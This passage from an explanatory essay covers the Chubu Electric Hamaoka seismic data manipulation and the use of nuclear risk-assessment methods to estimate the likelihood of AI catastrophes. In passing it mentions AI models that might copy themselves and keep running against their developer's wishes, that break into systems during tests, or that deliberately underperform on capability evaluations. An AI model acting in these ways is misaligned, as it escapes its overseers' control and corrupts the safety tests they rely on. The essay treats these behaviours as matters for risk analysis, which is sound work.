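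According to Kamisawa, Method 2 followed a May 2018 request from the regulator that Chubu treat a fault just west of the plant as active and assume it could rupture to within 5 km of the surface instead of 8 km. Chubu's highest figures for shaking from that fault were 1,115 gal horizontally and 535 gal vertically, just below its general design values of 1,200 and 600. Kamisawa suspects that staff were trying to stay below those values, but calls this a guess. The regulator broadly approved the 1,200 gal value in September 2023, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026).

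### How the manipulation came out

Employees raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). TerraDaily reported that a whistleblower alerted the regulator in February 2025. The regulator investigated, suspended its review that December, and inspected Chubu's headquarters after the company publicly disclosed the matter on 5 January 2026. The regulator's chairman called the conduct "a fabrication".

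A committee of outside lawyers reported in September that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved misconduct such as false explanations and concealment. Records were too incomplete to judge the other 17. The committee found that staff had felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart. Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. On 1 December Xinhua cited Japanese media reports that the regulator's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

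Kamisawa also blames the regulator for not checking the underlying data. Even a peer review panel that follows a study from the start could miss Method 2 if it saw only the final 20 motions. A reviewer who chose the random numbers for the simulations, or demanded to see every discarded run, would be much more likely to catch it.

The manipulation may have started after an earthquake that exceeded an earlier estimate. In August 2009 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake shook Unit 5 nearly three times as hard as Units 1 to 4, because soft ground beneath it amplified the waves. Chubu later proposed a design value of 2,000 gal for Unit 5, compared with 1,200 gal for its neighbours. Kyodo's July 2026 article *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* quoted an unnamed source who said the rigging might have begun during efforts to restart Unit 5 after that earthquake. The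 claim rests on one source, but it is consistent with the lawyers' finding that the practice began by around 2012.

According to Kyodo, the shaking at Unit 5 partly exceeded its design limits. If the shaking exceeded the upper of the two levels used for older Japanese plants, this was the fifth such earthquake worldwide between 2005 and 2024. Adding it to the earlier count would raise the estimated rate from one exceedance per site in about 840 years to one in about 690.

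## Applying these methods to AI catastrophes

Analysts have 90,000 years of history for even a single volcano such as Aso. Chatbots built on large language models, programs trained to predict text, have been in wide use for about four years, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe in that time. Researchers trying to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is have started to borrow methods from nuclear safety, with mixed success.

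### What counts as the event

To estimate a frequency, an analyst needs to define a catastrophe mode, meaning a specific route from an AI system to mass harm, because "AI catastrophe" is too vague. For example, criminals might use a model to break into the controls of a power grid and cause a blackout lasting weeks. Or a model might copy itself to outside computers, keep running against its developer's wishes and do large-scale damage. These two modes have different causes and call for different safeguards, as pipe breaks and tsunamis do at a nuclear plant.

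According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone estimating a probability must also state the setting in which people use the system, the time period, and the evidence and assumptions. The paper scores pathways to catastrophe but offers no way to convert the scores into probabilities. It also allows for disasters that a count of sudden catastrophes would miss, such as people permanently losing control of their institutions through gradual change.

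The unit used to state a probability matters too. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same harm can look improbable per interaction and likely per year. If one interaction in a billion caused serious harm and people had 20 billion interactions a year, an average of 20 a year would cause serious harm.

### What four clean years show

Zero catastrophes in four years give a Jeffreys mean of 0.5/4, or 0.125 a year, and a 95% upper bound of 0.48 a year. Any technology with four years and no catastrophes would have the same mean, equivalent to one catastrophe every eight years. If the true frequency were 0.48 a year, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing none in four years. At one in 100 a year the chance would be 96%, and at one in 10,000 a year 99.96%, so the record hardly distinguishes these last two frequencies.

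Measuring exposure in user-years instead of calendar years does not lower the estimated annual frequency, even though so many people have used these systems. Suppose the four years contain a billion user-years. The Jeffreys mean is then 0.5 per billion user-years. Average use was 250 million user-years a year, so the estimate is still 0.125 a year. If use has since grown to a billion user-years a year, the estimate rises to 0.5 a year, because the method assumes that risk grows in proportion to use.

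User-years are not independent either. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so a flaw in it can affect all of them at once, much as one storm can reach every reactor on a coast. Developers also keep replacing the models. An analyst who counted only experience with the current generation, and had six months of it, would estimate a mean rate of one catastrophe a year.

### Events that would leave no one to record them

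Anyone who counts past human extinctions will find zero, whether the yearly chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two, because observers exist only in histories where it did not happen. This is called an observer selection effect.

People disagree about whether surviving without a catastrophe is evidence that catastrophes are rare. The chance of surviving four years is 13.5% if the frequency is 0.5 a year and 96% if it is 0.01, so an ordinary Bayesian update favours the lower frequency by a factor of seven. Some argue that this update is invalid because a living analyst was certain to find a clean record in either case. Others argue that the analyst's survival is itself evidence, just as a prisoner who hears every shot from a firing squad miss can reasonably infer that the marksmen meant to miss, even though a dead prisoner could not have inferred anything. The dispute has little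 practical effect with only four years of data, since even the full update leaves an upper bound of 0.48 a year.

Selection can also bias counts of smaller disasters that sometimes escalate. If half of all large AI accidents went on to kill everyone, survivors would have seen only the accidents that didn't, and would estimate half the true frequency. Selection has almost no effect on counts of catastrophes that kill a million people, because billions would remain to record them.

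### Existing estimates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns PSA into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. The assessor lists the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces routes to harm, both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Because data are so scarce, the assessor places likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of giving exact values, and writes down the reasons.

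Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the framework's suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

If an assessor can only narrow each of three factors to a tenfold range, their product can vary by a factor of 1,000.

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, proposed a more detailed method in December 2025. It has six steps:

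1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The lists for cyberattacks gave 560 combinations, which the team had to cut to a handful.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values for a world without AI, using past attacks.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, in practice benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
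5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by random sampling.

The fifth step uses the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. For each value, experts give the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them in private. The team tested one of its reviewers by falsifying three of twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

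*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected yearly damage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five invented security experts.

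In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. When the team combined all the inputs, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The humans also disagreed with one another most about quantities. One of them apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure three times lower. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

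The largest panel estimated the probabilities of outcomes directly, without decomposing them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each of 24 risks, saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Assuming no additional safeguards, the experts gave that level an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

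| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent rate, per year | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 0.048 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 0.047 | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 0.040 | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 0.036 | 7% |

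The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of around 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

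These risks overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both of the first two rows, and competition is more a cause of accidents than a separate catastrophe mode. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. That chance would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, but it could be little more than 20% if they all described the same few disasters.

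### Which nuclear methods carry over

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the obstacles to better estimates. It contrasts AI with the nuclear industry, where analysts can specify and bound the ways a system fails. This is truer of pipe failures than of tsunamis, since the logic tree for Fukushima had no branch for a magnitude 9 earthquake. It is more useful to compare the two fields one method at a time.

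Breaking a catastrophe into steps partly works for AI. Experts can more easily judge whether a criminal group would get into a network than whether there will be a catastrophe. But Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can diagram the parts of a neural network and combine their failure rates, as engineers can for a power system. They compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

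The steps also depend on one another. Suppose an attack has five steps and a new model has a 10% chance of being able to do each. The chance that it can do all five is one in 100,000 if these abilities are independent, but 10% if one underlying skill governs them all. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Measuring the dependence between inputs takes many more judgments, since five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking for the probability of each step given success in the step before.

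Attackers are harder to model than cracks in pipes because they respond to defences. A criminal who finds one route blocked will try another. Most of the risk models describe a fixed attack against fixed defences, so they can go out of date as soon as either side adapts.

Documented expert panels carry over best to AI because they are designed to cope with missing data. Even so, the AI panels had less to work with than a Level 3 SSHAC study. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biology. Simulated experts cost less than real ones, but the workshop paper includes the objection that this uses AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems.

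Many predictions about AI can be checked within a few years, so they can serve as test questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%.

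Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, but a single faster trend could explain all four surprises, so they count as fewer than four independent failures. The forecasters also overestimated progress in clean technology, expecting green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did. More important for catastrophe estimates, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Weighting participants by their scores, as Cooke's method does, would not have settled whether the optimists or the pessimists about extinction deserved more trust. Neither Murray's team nor Saeri's used such weights.

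Precursors are starting to appear. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had disrupted what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Murray and colleagues cite the case as a sign that AI is already increasing the risk of cyberattacks. A precursor to loss of control might be a model that broke into a real company's system during a security test because the testers had mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

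An analyst can use such events by multiplying their frequency by the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's tests produce four a year. The estimate is one catastrophe in 250 years if one in 1,000 would escalate to mass harm, and one in 2.5 million years if one in ten million would. Engineers can narrow this range for a reactor because they know which pumps would have to fail next, but an analyst would have to guess what a model might do after breaking in. The count is also uncertain. Jackson and colleagues note that incident databases often leave out what the AI system contributed and that developers have reasons not to publicise failures. Workshop participants suggested a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

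Analysts can only partly make up for the lack of long records on AI catastrophes. For misuse, they can start from the history of attacks without AI. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on how often such attacks occur. This baseline will become harder to measure as attackers adopt AI for routine work. Loss of control over an AI system has no similar baseline because there is no earlier version of the event to count.

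AI catastrophes have no counterpart to the strength of rock either. The size of the world's population limits the number of deaths but not their probability. A mathematical proof that a system cannot do something would be the closest equivalent. Wisakanto and colleagues consider provable guarantees the most dependable kind, but advanced AI systems lack them. Developers instead test whether a model can perform dangerous tasks. A model may fail at a task it is able to perform because the testers did not bring out its full ability, or because it deliberately underperformed.

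When the calculated risk is tiny, most of the real risk may come from model error, in this case the chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability. Murray and colleagues expect that chance to outweigh every other input once analysts include it.

Later events can test parts of an estimate. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will increase substantially once AI can solve all the tasks in one benchmark, a rise that security firms should be able to detect. The team also wants to publish predictions before controlled experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out an attack. Like counting how often shaking exceeds the 475-year level, these tests can reveal errors in the common steps but not in the rare escalation to catastrophe. Even for the common steps, AI abilities and defences change at the same time, so it is hard to tell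 which caused a rise or fall in attacks.

### A worked scenario

In one example mode, criminal groups use AI to attack electricity grids, and one attack causes more than $100 billion in damage. The frequency of this mode is the product of four inputs, which are independent. The ranges below are invented, and each covers 90% of a lognormal distribution.

| Input | 90% range | Highest divided by lowest | Share of total uncertainty |
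|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10–100 | 10 | 8% |
| Attempts per group per year | 1–4 | 4 | 3% |
| Chance that an attempt causes a blackout | 0.1–3% | 30 | 17% |
| Chance that a blackout causes $100 billion in damage | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 72% |

The last column is each input's share of the variance in the logarithm of the result. The median frequency is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one catastrophe in about 9,000 years. The 90% range runs from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻³. The mean is 2.4 × 10⁻³, or one in about 420 years, because the highest values contribute most of it.

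The chance of escalation is by far the most important input, and benchmarks provide the least information about it. If researchers learned the exact chance that an attempt causes a blackout, and it equaled the median, the mean would fall by about 40%. If they instead narrowed the range for escalation from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of ten around the same median, the mean would fall by a factor of seven.

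Dependence between the inputs also matters, because the conditions that make a grid easy to break into may also make a blackout hard to end. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the last two inputs leaves the median unchanged but triples the mean. Four years without an event cannot test any of these versions, since even a frequency of one in 140 years would produce such a record 97% of the time.

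Some comparisons are less sensitive to the escalation estimate. If AI triples the chance that an attempt succeeds and changes nothing else, it triples the frequency of catastrophe, whatever the chance of escalation. Murray and colleagues' method focuses on increases of this kind. However, AI could also make blackouts harder to end, and then the comparison would also depend on the escalation estimate, which is the least certain input.

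### Whether to quantify at all

The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody has a full list of catastrophe modes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of. An analyst cannot assign a probability to an event in the last group. Murray and colleagues include a "leak" term for missing routes in their formulas, but set it to zero for simplicity. Participants at the 2026 workshop suggested that many current methods may give only lower bounds.

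Carpenter and colleagues respond by trying to reduce the number of unimagined events. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. They took the idea from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium across Atlanta. Keeping the groups separate makes sense because people overestimate the probability of events that make a good story. However, writing more scenarios can't show how many events remain unimagined.

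Critics also object to false precision. Workshop participants doubted that complex models were worth building with such poor data, since extra detail can make a guess look like a measurement. AI systems also change quickly. Experts may need a month of part-time work to complete one risk model, and a stronger system may appear before they finish.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) prefer to plan without probabilities. They note that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than one in 100,000 years. Pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a virus that spreads from people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues instead collect varied AI scenarios and ask which government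 abilities would help in most of them. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 abilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked high under most decision rules. They treat the ranking as provisional because at most two people rated each ability.

Defenders of quantification answer that decisions already imply probabilities. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster. On average, the safeguard pays for itself if the disaster's probability is above 2% a year, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower. A company's refusal is weaker evidence of its beliefs, because other people would bear most of the damage.

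Ranking abilities by the number of scenarios in which they help also involves weights, because it assumes that the scenarios matter about equally. Without that assumption, an ability that helps in eight scenarios out of ten may not be better than one that helps in five. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of 15 US national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities. They try to reduce such bias by choosing scenarios that differ in specified ways, and they accept that planners could add explicit weights.

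Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modelers have to find the mistake, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is consistent with almost any outcome. This argument works best for frequent harms such as ransomware. A wrong estimate of a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for decades, and people may trust it because it is a number, as happened with WASH-1400 until the Lewis panel's review.
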